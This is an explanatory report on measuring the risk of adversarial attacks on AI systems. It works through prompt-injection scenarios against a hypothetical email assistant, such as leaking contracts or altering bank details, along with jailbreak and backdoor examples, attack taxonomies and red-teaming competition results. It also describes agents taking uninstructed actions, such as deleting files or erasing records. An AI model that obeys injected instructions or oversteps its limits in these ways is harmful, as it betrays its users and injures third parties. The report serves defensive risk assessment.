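# Quantifying the risk of adversarial attacks on AI systems: what a risk management framework needs

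## Attacks on AI systems and what it means to quantify their risk

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI system give wrong or harmful output, leak information or stop working. An attacker might alter an image so that a classifier misreads it, add false examples to a model's training data, or hide an instruction in a document that a chatbot will summarise. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the first attacks on training data to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and count more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning published between 2021 and July 2024.

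A company or agency deciding whether to deploy an AI system and how much to spend protecting it needs to know how often attackers will try, how often they will succeed and what each success will cost. Research on better defences does not answer those questions by itself. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, complained that in the machine-learning community lowering risk meant almost exclusively building more robust models. An organisation can also transfer a risk to someone else, avoid it by not using the system, or accept it, but it can hardly choose among these options without some idea of how large the risk is.

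Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI". The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduced in full, keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for now, so both terms cover the same systems.

### The main kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor that focuses on agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The basic families of attack are as follows.

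In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a model already in use so that the model produces a wrong output. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed-limit signs. Another example is malware that its author has modified to get past a machine-learning detector.

Poisoning happens during training. The attacker controls some of the training data, or tampers with the model before a supplier passes it on. In a backdoor attack, which is one type of poisoning, the model behaves normally until the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Developers of large models collect much of their training data from public websites, where attackers can plant malicious examples.

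Attackers can usually carry out model extraction and privacy attacks just by sending a model questions and reading the answers. In model extraction, the attacker uses the answers to build a copy that performs about as well as the original, and can then study the copy to prepare other attacks. Privacy attacks try to uncover information about the training data, such as whether it included a certain patient's record or what that record contained.

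A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around the restrictions that a generative model's owner has placed on its output. The user is the attacker, and the person eventually harmed is often a third party.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material a language model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker. The user may only have asked for a summary of that material. The attack works because the model receives both its legitimate instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as text, through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data.

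Prompt injection becomes more serious as the model can take more actions. For example, a company assistant built on a language model might read an employee's incoming email, search the company's files and send messages. Anyone who knows the employee's address can then send the assistant text to read. An attacker might try to make it find a confidential contract and email it out. A subtler attack might make it give the wrong bank details for a supplier in a summary, or message the finance department in the employee's name. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could send text that keeps the assistant too busy with pointless work to be useful. The other families of attack apply too. For instance, if the company fine-tunes the model on old correspondence, an outsider who has written to the company has influenced the training data.

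### What counts as an attack on an AI system

An estimate of the risk from attacks on an AI system should exclude two other kinds of harm that are easily confused with such attacks, though both can be expensive. The first is the use of AI to attack people, as when a criminal writes fraudulent emails with a language model. The victims need not own any AI. The second is damage that an agent does without being asked to, such as deleting files to free up disk space.

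In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target, from a "control incident", where the AI system is the source and its action is "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. If a hostile email induces a company's AI assistant to forward a contract, the forwarding counts as instructed, and the company has suffered an attack. If the assistant forwards the same contract because it misjudged who was entitled to see it, that is a control incident. NIST may include a similar division in its general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's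 *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

It is harder to tell the cases apart in practice. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that conventional monitoring may not capture prompt injection, and that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident difficult to reproduce. A company that discovers a misdirected message may therefore never learn whether a hostile email caused it. If it records an attack as a malfunction, it will undercount successful attacks.

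A jailbreak can also be both an attack on an AI system and a step in an attack that uses AI. For example, someone might jailbreak a model to obtain malware and then use the malware against somebody else. The model's owner has to decide how much of the later harm to include in its risk estimate, and two owners who decide differently will get very different estimates for the same jailbreak.

### The vocabulary of risk

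A threat is anything that could cause harm. Here it means a person or group with a reason to attack and the means to do it. Breier and colleagues describe threats ranging from recreational attackers with few resources, through hacktivists and organised crime, to state-sponsored groups with nearly unlimited resources. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. One obvious vulnerability of the company assistant is that it cannot reliably separate its owner's instructions from text that arrives by email.

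A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that lowers the likelihood or impact of an attack. Examples include a filter on incoming mail and a rule that the employee must approve every outgoing message. Likelihood is the chance that an attack takes place and succeeds within a stated period. It means little without a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. For example, an assistant that holds up well against an amateur may still be vulnerable to an intelligence service.

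Impact is the harm an attack causes. Breier and colleagues separate an attack's immediate impact from its longer-term cost, which includes repairs, lost revenue, departing customers, fines and lawsuits. An estimate that counts only repairs will be too low. Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place, and as NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) points out, it falls directly on end users and other affected people, who may have had no part in accepting it.

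How likelihood and impact combine is less settled than the vocabulary might suggest. NIST describes risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which leaves open how to do the compositing. The simplest answer is to multiply, and the product is the expected loss. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick objected to that answer in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), a paper that grew out of the analysis of nuclear power plants. On their definition, a risk is the full set of answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? In symbols,

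R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its consequence, and the set runs over every scenario. The expected loss is what remains after multiplying each pᵢ by its xᵢ and adding up the products. Anyone who has the set can work out the expected loss. Nobody can work backwards from the expected loss to the set.

Expected loss alone doesn't show whether a company could survive an attack. Suppose attackers get the assistant to send embarrassing messages 100 times a year, at a cost of $1,000 each in staff time and apologies. Suppose also that about once a century they get it to hand over files whose loss costs the company $10 million. Each scenario adds $100,000 a year to the expected loss, but a company with $3 million in reserve could absorb the cost of the messages indefinitely, while the loss of the files would bankrupt it.

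Expected loss is still the right figure for deciding whether a control saves more than it costs, at least where no single loss could ruin the organisation. It also lets analysts add up losses from different systems. Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios can never be complete, so they suggested adding a catch-all entry for whatever the analyst has not thought of. For AI systems, that entry should be much larger than a token amount because, as Breier and colleagues note, new classes of attack are constantly emerging.

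Neither definition specifies how much risk is acceptable. NIST explicitly leaves organisations to set their own risk tolerance according to their circumstances, and Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend a level.

### Attempts, success and loss

For a given attack on a given system, the expected loss over a year breaks down into quantities that an analyst can try to estimate separately:

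expected annual loss = attempts per year × probability of success × loss per success

Attempts per year is the attempt frequency. Tests help estimate the probability of success by measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion of success under a stated threat model. Loss per success is the loss magnitude, averaged over the attacks that succeed. If the assistant receives 2,000 emails a year that carry hostile instructions, 0.5% of them work, and each success costs $20,000 on average, the company can expect ten successes and a loss of $200,000 a year. These figures are also invented. A mail filter that halved the success rate would save $100,000 a year and be well worth a price of $40,000, provided that attackers did not change their emails to get round it.

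The arithmetic is simple, but inconsistent units often cause errors. An attempt has to mean the same thing in every factor. If testers count a campaign of a hundred emails as one attempt but the mail log counts each email, the product will be many times too large. Success also has to be defined consistently. A rule that an employee must approve outgoing mail reduces the loss per success if success means that the assistant drafts the message the attacker wanted, but it reduces the probability of success if success means that the message leaves the company. Either definition works, but an analyst who applies both reductions counts the rule's effect twice.

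Averages can also obscure which attackers cause most of the loss. Suppose that 1,990 of those 2,000 emails are crude, succeed one time in a thousand and cost the company $5,000 per success. The other ten come from skilled attackers who know the company, succeed 30% of the time and take $300,000 per success. The crude emails then account for about $10,000 of expected loss a year and the skilled ones for $900,000. A risk estimate based on the success rate of crude attacks would miss nearly all of this loss. Estimating the quantities separately for each attack and each kind of attacker, then adding the results, avoids this error.

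Multiplication also compounds errors. If each of the three original figures could be too high or too low by a factor of three, their product could be off by a factor of 27, so the $200,000 estimate is consistent with anything from about $7,400 to $5.4 million. That range would still justify a control that costs $1,000 and removes most of the risk, but it would not settle whether to spend $100,000.

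The decomposition suits prompt injection and jailbreaks best, because their attempts are separate and an analyst can in principle count them. It fits poisoning less well, because poisoning may be a single act before the system goes into service and may cause no harm until the trigger appears. Model extraction may take thousands of queries that together make up one attempt. The formula still holds in these cases, but the analyst first has to choose and state what counts as one attempt.

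Many risk assessments don't use measured quantities for likelihood or impact. A qualitative assessment describes them in words, such as a high likelihood of prompt injection and a moderate impact. A semi-quantitative assessment uses numbers as labels for bands, so a likelihood of 4 out of 5 and an impact of 5 out of 5 might give a score of 20. These scores are usually ordinal. They rank risks, but the distances and ratios between them have no meaning, so a score of 20 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 10. A quantitative assessment uses quantities that keep their meaning outside the assessment, such as dollars per year or successes per thousand attempts. A loss of $200,000 is twice a loss of $100,000, and a manager can compare it with the price of a filter, which isn't possible with an ordinal score.

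A verbal rating such as "high" is useful because it does not suggest more precision than the evidence supports, and the evidence is thin for several kinds of attack. But two assessors can agree on the rating while having in mind likelihoods that differ by a factor of ten. NIST also cautions that being unable to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

### Why anyone called for a separate framework

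US federal agencies could use such estimates in a process they already have, the NIST Risk Management Framework (RMF), which sets out seven steps for securing and authorising federal information systems. In outline, staff rate a system by the harm a breach would do, select controls from a standard catalogue, put them in place and check them. A senior official then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, and monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. The similarly named AI RMF, from which *Framing Risk* comes, is separate, voluntary guidance on AI risks of all kinds.

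Breier and colleagues argued in 2020 that general frameworks of this sort would not extend to machine learning, because they predated adversarial attacks on models. Part of the argument concerns specification. Programmers write conventional software to a description of what it should do, and a tester can check the software against that description. A learned model's behaviour depends on the data developers built it from. No document lists the company assistant's correct response to every email, so a tester often has to judge whether a response is a failure.

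The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings of a hundred words, and the assistant could receive any of them. An ordinary email program also accepts more inputs than anyone could try, so Breier and colleagues overstate the contrast when they conclude that exhaustive testing, which they say is very common in traditional software development, is hard to impossible for machine learning. Testers of ordinary software can, however, read the code and sort inputs into groups that the program treats alike, so that one test can stand for many. Testers of a learned model have no such groups to rely on, because the model may respond differently to two emails that look equivalent to a person.

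They also note that outputs vary. Many trained classifiers usually return the same answer to the same input, but most language models in use do not, because the software picks each word partly at random. The same hostile email may fail on one attempt and work on the next. A single test therefore shows very little, and the tester has to report how often the attack succeeds over many trials. Breier and colleagues observe that even without an attacker, the probability that a model gives the correct result never reaches 1, and an attacker may try to lower it slightly without anyone noticing.

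Others have drawn a milder conclusion from similar facts. In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme on technology policy brought together specialists from industry, universities and government. Most participants endorsed the recommendation that organisations use a risk management framework covering security throughout an AI system's life. They also wanted practitioners to experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI vulnerabilities, which differs from building a new process alongside the old one. NIST similarly argues that treating AI risks together with other critical risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy, is more efficient and gives a more integrated result.

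Missing specifications, untestable inputs and varying outputs make it harder to estimate the probability that an attack will succeed, and they cast doubt on controls designed for conventional software. But they don't seem to be reasons for an agency to stop rating its systems, choosing controls or holding an official accountable for the residual risk.

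## Naming attacks so that two assessments can be compared

Suppose two assessors test the company assistant against prompt injection, and one reports a success rate of 1% while the other reports 40%. They may have found the same weakness, with the first counting single emails and the second counting campaigns of fifty. If each hostile email works 1% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who sends fifty will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A reader couldn't tell from the percentages alone that the assessors had counted different things, and averaging the two figures would be meaningless.

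Canonicalising attacks means agreeing on one name for each attack and one set of facts to record about it, so that two assessors record the same attack in the same way. Security staff have had shared names for flaws in ordinary software since 1999, but attacks on AI systems have several sets of names, and none of the main ones covers every fact that a risk estimate needs.

### The minimum record

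A fact belongs in the record of a test if changing that fact alone could change the estimate of risk. The attacker's goal belongs there because an email that extracts a contract may use the same trick as one that only keeps the assistant busy, but cause a very different loss. The stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs also belongs there. If an attacker plants a hostile message in the old correspondence on which the company will fine-tune its model, a mail filter installed after training can't keep that message out of the training data.

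Access means which parts of the system the attacker can use. An outsider who can only send email has less access than an employee who can question the assistant all day. Knowledge covers both the model and the controls around it, since an attacker who knows the filter's rules can write emails that pass. The attempt budget is the number of tries the attacker gets, along with any limit on money or computing time. This budget alone explains the gap between 1% and 40%. The success criterion specifies whether a drafted message counts as a success or only a message that leaves the company.

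The record also needs the affected system and its version. For the assistant, that includes the model, the tools it can use and the controls in place. A date helps too, because a supplier may update a hosted model without the customer changing anything. An invented record for the attack on the confidential contract might look like this:

| Fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain a confidential contract |
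| Stage | Deployment |
| Access | Can send email to one employee, cannot log in |
| Knowledge | Knows which assistant the company uses, does not know the filter's rules |
| Attempt budget | 50 emails in one week |
| Success criterion | The contract reaches an outside address |
| System and version | Assistant release 3.2 with file search and outgoing mail; filter on, employee approval off; tested 4 November 2026 |

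An analyst can still compare two tests with different records, because the records show what to adjust for. The table leaves out how often such attacks occur and how much loss they cause, which no test of the assistant can measure.

### How NIST classifies attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. They divide systems into predictive ones, such as a malware detector, and generative ones, such as the company assistant. An attacker may want to make either type unavailable, make it produce wrong output (an integrity violation) or obtain restricted information from it (a privacy compromise). For generative systems they add a fourth goal, misuse, which is the aim of a jailbreak. Their "privacy" includes what most security staff call confidentiality, so the theft of a contract is a privacy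 compromise even if the contract contains no personal data.

In this scheme, an attacker of a generative system can have four kinds of access. They may control some of the training data, query the model, change its parameters, or control resources that it will read while in use. For example, someone who emails a company's AI assistant has resource control, even if they have never logged in.

The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge of the system are white-box (complete), black-box (little or none) and grey-box (anything in between). White-box tests show how a system performs in the worst case, while Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. They classify adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, as white-box. A risk assessor would do better to record knowledge of the defence separately, because a former employee might know exactly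 how the mail filter works but nothing about the model's parameters.

NIST published the first edition in January 2024. According to SC Media, the March 2025 edition added a standardised index, separate subsections on poisoned data and poisoned models from suppliers, and a section on agents. It also renamed "abuse" attacks "misuse" attacks. Apostol Vassilev told SC Media that the change was meant to handle a wider range of exploits and to match other standards. Misuse includes jailbreaks, some data poisoning and attempts to remove a model's restrictions by fine-tuning, so a count of abuse attacks under the first edition isn't comparable with a count of misuse attacks under the second.

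The index gives attacks numbers that an assessor can cite. Prompt injection through material the model reads, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, is NISTAML.015. The number is the same whether the attacker targets availability, integrity or privacy, so it identifies only the method, and the assessor has to record the goal as well. Model poisoning, however, has three numbers, so software that counted distinct numbers would count it three times. The numbers are NISTAML.011 for attacks on availability, NISTAML.026 for attacks on integrity and NISTAML.051 for attacks through a supplier.

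Two careful assessors could also pick different numbers for the same event. For example, the theft of a contract through the assistant's access to company files could plausibly go under NISTAML.039, the index's privacy entry for "compromising connected resources". Assessors would avoid most such disagreements by recording the number for how the attacker got in, followed by the number for the attacker's goal. The contract theft would then be NISTAML.015 with NISTAML.03, the number for privacy compromises.

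NIST released the draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 with a new index of attacks on agentic systems alongside the general one, and invited comments until 18 December. The extra index could help with attacks like the contract theft, because "prompt injection" names only the first step. Most of the harm comes afterwards, when the assistant searches the files and sends one out. But assessors could file the same attack in either index. A record should therefore cite the edition as well as the number, and the 2025 numbers are safer to use while the draft can still change.

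Vassilev and colleagues do not classify attacks by attempt budget, success criterion or system version. That is reasonable for a taxonomy, which sorts kinds of attack and not individual tests. But a result reported only as "NISTAML.015, 40%" omits these details, so, like the two assessors' percentages, it cannot be compared with another result.

### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a knowledge base called *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2026) for people who defend deployed AI systems. It is organised by tactics. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step of an operation, such as gaining access to a model, and a technique is a way of achieving it. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts roughly 101 techniques under 16 tactics in the May 2026 release and advises readers to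 cite the release because the counts keep growing.

MITRE's lists of techniques and case studies may now grow faster, because it has moved to monthly releases and made it easier for outsiders to propose additions (MITRE, 2026). It has also added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. The filter helps defenders decide what to look at first, but a technique's maturity doesn't show how often attackers use it.

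ATLAS's step-by-step arrangement helps defenders find places to interrupt an attack. When investigating OpenClaw, an open-source agent that completes tasks without continuous human oversight, MITRE (2026) mapped the attacks onto ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. A control at a chokepoint can stop several attacks that begin or end differently. NIST's taxonomy is less suited to this work because it classifies an attack as a whole and doesn't describe the order of events.

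OWASP, a community of application security specialists, publishes short lists of the most serious risks so that developers know which protections to put in first. Its list for applications built on language models opens with *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. OWASP counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and also includes cases where users trigger unexpected behaviour by accident. This broad category may suit developers, since some of the same safeguards help in all these cases, but it is a problem for analysts estimating the risk from attacks because a tally of LLM01 events may mix hostile emails with jailbreaks and accidents.

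In ATLAS, the email that steals the contract is AML.T0051.001, which MITRE's *Indirect* defines as injecting prompts through a separate data channel that the model takes in. This is a sub-technique of AML.T0051. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* says such an injection can give the attacker a foothold for further steps, so a complete ATLAS description would add entries for the file search and the outgoing message. The same email is LLM01:2025 (indirect) on the OWASP list and NISTAML.015 with NISTAML.03 in NIST's 2025 index.

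An assessor can convert a detailed entry into a broad one but not the reverse. An event recorded as AML.T0051.001 belongs under LLM01, but an assessor who sees only LLM01 can't tell whether an outsider sent the assistant a hostile email or an employee typed something odd. Assessors who expect to share results should record the most specific entry they can and derive the others from it.

### Lists of software flaws

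Two public lists supply many of the names used for flaws in ordinary software. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list assigns numbers to individual flaws in products, usually in specific versions. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. Many CVE entries can be examples of one CWE entry. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) examines what would happen if flaws in machine learning also received CVE numbers.

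Much security work depends on these numbers. The CVE list grew from about 1,500 flaws in 1999 to about 140,000 by August 2020. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST operates, requires a CVE number for every entry. As Spring and colleagues explain, when federal rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the database". Commercial scanners often identify which version of a program a machine is running and look up the corresponding numbers. Agencies and scanners can therefore easily miss a flaw that has no number.

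Both lists name flaws, but a risk estimate needs names for attacks. The company assistant can't separate its owner's instructions from incoming text, and a thief, a fraudster and a saboteur can all exploit that one flaw, with different success rates and losses. A CVE number could therefore help describe the affected system but couldn't replace the rest of the record.

Spring and colleagues distinguish between flaws in an installation's configuration, a product's code, a protocol that several products follow, and an underlying algorithm. AI software has many flaws in its code, and the existing lists handle them well. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, has a CVE entry for a buffer overflow. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and suppliers disclose flaws, has a numbered note about PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about data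 in plain language. Attackers could use prompt injection to run their own code through PandasAI. That case involves a specific feature of one product, and the supplier can change it.

### Flaws that are hard to list

Flaws in algorithms fit the lists less comfortably. In March 2020, CERT/CC published note VU#425163 about neural network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. The note's four authors treated the whole class as vulnerable. In slightly simplified form, their claim is that for a trained classifier f and an input x, an attacker can find another input x′ such that

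|x′ − x| < ε and f(x′) = y′,

where y′ is a wrong label of the attacker's choosing and ε is the largest change allowed.

The claim doesn't specify ε, and it can't hold for every ε, because a small enough change to a confidently classified input won't change its label. The effort required reportedly ranges from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. Two assessors could therefore test the same classifier for VU#425163 with different values of ε and different time limits, and reach opposite conclusions.

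The CVE system had precedents for giving such a broad flaw a single number. Under the CVE rules that Spring and colleagues quote, a protocol that nobody could use securely received one number for all the products that used it. The CVE list also has an entry for a weakness in MD5, an older cryptographic algorithm. Suppliers could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm, but CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution for classifiers. It recommended training them on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out, and surrounding them with ordinary defences. It notified no vendors and left the components of the severity score blank.

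If nearly every image classifier has this flaw, listing it in an assessment won't help a buyer choose between two of them. The buyer needs to know how large a change the attacker must make and how much computing time it takes to find that change. Those facts belong in the record, under the success criterion and the attempt budget.

Jailbreaks raise a different problem, because the same jailbreak may work through countless wordings. Numbering each wording would be useless, since an attacker could change a word and have an unlisted jailbreak. CERT/CC has instead numbered the underlying idea. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (January 2025) is a single note on a jailbreak that users could start "in a variety of ways". Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) has one number for two jailbreaks that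 affected several services. The number of notes is therefore a poor guide to the number of jailbreaks.

Grouping jailbreaks by idea still seems the better choice, but someone has to judge when two wordings express the same idea, and wordings in one group may succeed at very different rates. Assessors can make their results easier to compare by recording how they chose the wordings they tested. The best of a hundred wordings will usually succeed much more often than one picked at random from the same hundred, even though both are recorded under the same jailbreak name.

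Some flaws have no patch. For an ordinary program, the CVE entry lists the affected versions, and customers can remove the flaw by installing a corrected one. The company assistant has no corrected version that reliably separates instructions from email. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the impact. If the assistant's flaw had a CVE number, an agency ordered to patch all known vulnerabilities would have to switch the assistant off to comply.

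If the agency instead listed the flaw as permanently open, an assistant with no controls would have the same entry as one whose every outgoing message needs an employee's approval, though their risks differ greatly. The agency can avoid this by listing the controls together with the system's version. The success rates before and after it adds a control are then measurements of the same flaw on two recorded versions of the system.

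### Whether AI flaws need a process of their own

A workshop that CSET and Stanford held in July 2022 addressed this question. Its report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), describes four differences between AI vulnerabilities and traditional software vulnerabilities.

AI vulnerabilities generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so developers often can't predict them before training the model. Repairing them may require expensive retraining or make the model worse at its ordinary tasks, and may be impossible. They may also be short-lived or limited to some copies of a model. If a company retrains its model constantly, or tunes a separate copy for each device, an attack that works on one version may fail on another. People are also often deeply uncertain about what counts as a vulnerability.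 Sunglasses make a face harder for a recognition system to identify, but most people don't wear them for that purpose.

Musser and colleagues also give reasons for extending the existing processes, which are meant to be general enough for new classes of vulnerability. People have been trying to evade spam filters for decades, and in their view, vulnerabilities in today's deep neural networks don't differ in kind from those in older models. They adopt CERT/CC's broad definition of a vulnerability, which covers any conditions or behaviour that let someone breach a security policy, even an unwritten one, and doesn't require a coding error or a patch.

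For naming, the case for extension is stronger. A flaw that nobody could have predicted is harder to find, but no harder to name once someone has found it. An assessor can deal with short-lived and local flaws by recording the version and the date. If a flaw is difficult to repair, the system's owner may have to choose between mitigating it and switching the system off, but two assessors can still use the same name for it.

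The uncertainty about what counts is more serious. A security policy can resolve it, but only for one system at a time. Sunglasses violate the policy at a border gate where travellers must show their faces, but not at the entrance to a shop, even if the shop uses the same recognition software. The recorded success criterion therefore has to reflect the tested system's policy. Many chatbot owners will find this awkward because they have never written down precisely what their chatbot must refuse to do.

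The CVE rules of 2020 left room for the same disagreement. If a product's owner considered an issue a vulnerability, it had to count as one. Otherwise, the roughly 120 organisations that could assign CVE numbers largely decided. The same jailbreak could therefore get a CVE number at one supplier but not at another, because the first regarded it as a security flaw and the second as a lapse in content moderation.

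Extending the processes would also take more than adding entries to a list, because disclosure usually depends on a supplier who can correct the flaw a researcher reports. VU#425163 had no such supplier. Spring and colleagues expected CVE numbers to help mainly with communication. Academic researchers already knew the flaws in machine-learning algorithms well, but had no clear way to reach the people who run the systems. With a shared number, both groups can refer to the same flaw even when neither has a fix.

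### How a definition changes a count

Assessors who agree on every name can still disagree about which events to count. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) classifies an agent's uninstructed actions as a control incident only if they are significant and compromise policies, controls or security measures set by its operator. A footnote excludes actions whose primary cause is prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model.

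Suppose the company discovers that its assistant sent twelve messages last year that it should not have sent, all of them significant. Investigators trace five to hostile emails and four to the assistant's own misjudgement, but can't explain the other three. Depending on the cause of those three, the company had between four and seven control incidents and between five and eight successful attacks. If 2,000 hostile emails arrived during the year, the attack success rate was between 0.25% and 0.4%. Reporting twelve "AI incidents" would also be correct, but dividing twelve by 2,000 would give a success rate of 0.6%, at least one and a half times the true rate.

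Some events belong in both categories. A hostile email might tell the assistant to forward a contract, and the assistant might then delete the record of forwarding it without being told to. The agencies acknowledge that the categories overlap, since an agent that breaks into another organisation's system without direction causes both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. Adding the two totals would count such events twice.

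In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot for organisations that other people's agents might harm. He counted more than 80 unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing, while the laboratories had disclosed roughly 30, so even people who study the same events reach different totals.

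He is right that organisations that keep only a register of control incidents would miss their successful prompt injections. They would probably miss the failed ones too, since the agencies define a near miss as something that could have become a control incident. But these events can still count as cybersecurity incidents. The federal definition, which the agencies also quote, includes any occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality of information without lawful authority, and an email that extracts a contract clearly meets it. To estimate the risk from attacks, an analyst needs the two kinds of incident in separate columns.

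ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop on AI incidents asked for common reporting formats and consistent terminology. Such a format would be most useful if it kept the facts of an event separate from its classification. The company would record what the assistant received, what it did, and what investigators know about the cause, or that the cause is unknown. If the agencies later change the definition of a control incident, the company can then recount its twelve messages.

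## How likely a given attack is to succeed

Assessors who record attacks in the same way can then estimate how often those attacks work. The usual measure is the attack success rate. If testers send the company assistant 1,000 hostile emails and five of them extract a confidential document, the rate is 0.5%.

That figure describes the 1,000 test emails, while the company cares about the emails that attackers will send next year. It is really using the test to estimate a probability. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this the attack success probability, α. In its simplest form,

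α = P(s(R) = 1),

where R is the system's response to one attempt, and s(R) equals 1 if the response meets the success criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The probability has no value until someone fixes the threat model, the success criterion and the attempt budget, as in the record of any test, and also the set of tasks from which the attempts come. If the attacker gets several attempts at each goal, someone has to decide whether one success among them is enough. Changing any of these produces a different α, so two accurate tests can give very different rates for the same model.

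Published attack success rates for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 vary widely between tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a rate of 0.5% for single attempts on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. VentureBeat reports 7.03% for single attempts by an automated attacker in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards on, and about 31% in a web browser without safeguards.

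Papers on classifiers often report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. Suppose a mail filter labels 950 of 1,000 messages correctly, and an attacker can alter 190 of those 950 so that the filter gets them wrong. The filter still labels 760 of the 1,000 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 76%. The attack success rate is 190/950, or 20%, because it covers only the messages that the filter labeled correctly before the attack. Subtracting the robust accuracy from 100% gives a higher figure, 24%, because it also counts the 50 messages that the filter got wrong without an attack.

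The attack success rate also differs from the probability of a breach within a year, which depends on how often attackers try. At 0.5% per email, two hostile emails a year give the company about a 1% chance of at least one breach. With 2,000 a year, the chance exceeds 99.99% if each email succeeds or fails independently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also warns that OpenAI's published rates measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

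### Two public competitions

Gray Swan runs competitions in which members of the public attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, across 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, participants had to make a medical clerk agent reveal another patient's records, which its instructions told it never to do. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges ruled on the attempts first, and human experts handled appeals.

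More than 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, and a session can presumably contain several attempts. Both figures are legitimate, but an analyst who multiplied 12.7% by the number of hostile emails in a log would overestimate the number of successes nearly fourfold. Counted by scenario, the success rate is 100%, since participants eventually broke every model in every scenario.

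The 12.7% also combines two quite different threats. Attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when participants chatted with the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material the agent would read. The second threat is closer to the company assistant's situation, because outsiders can email it but can't log in.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor that tested only hidden instructions. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate again depends on the denominator. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions succeeded. Participants succeeded at least once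 against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

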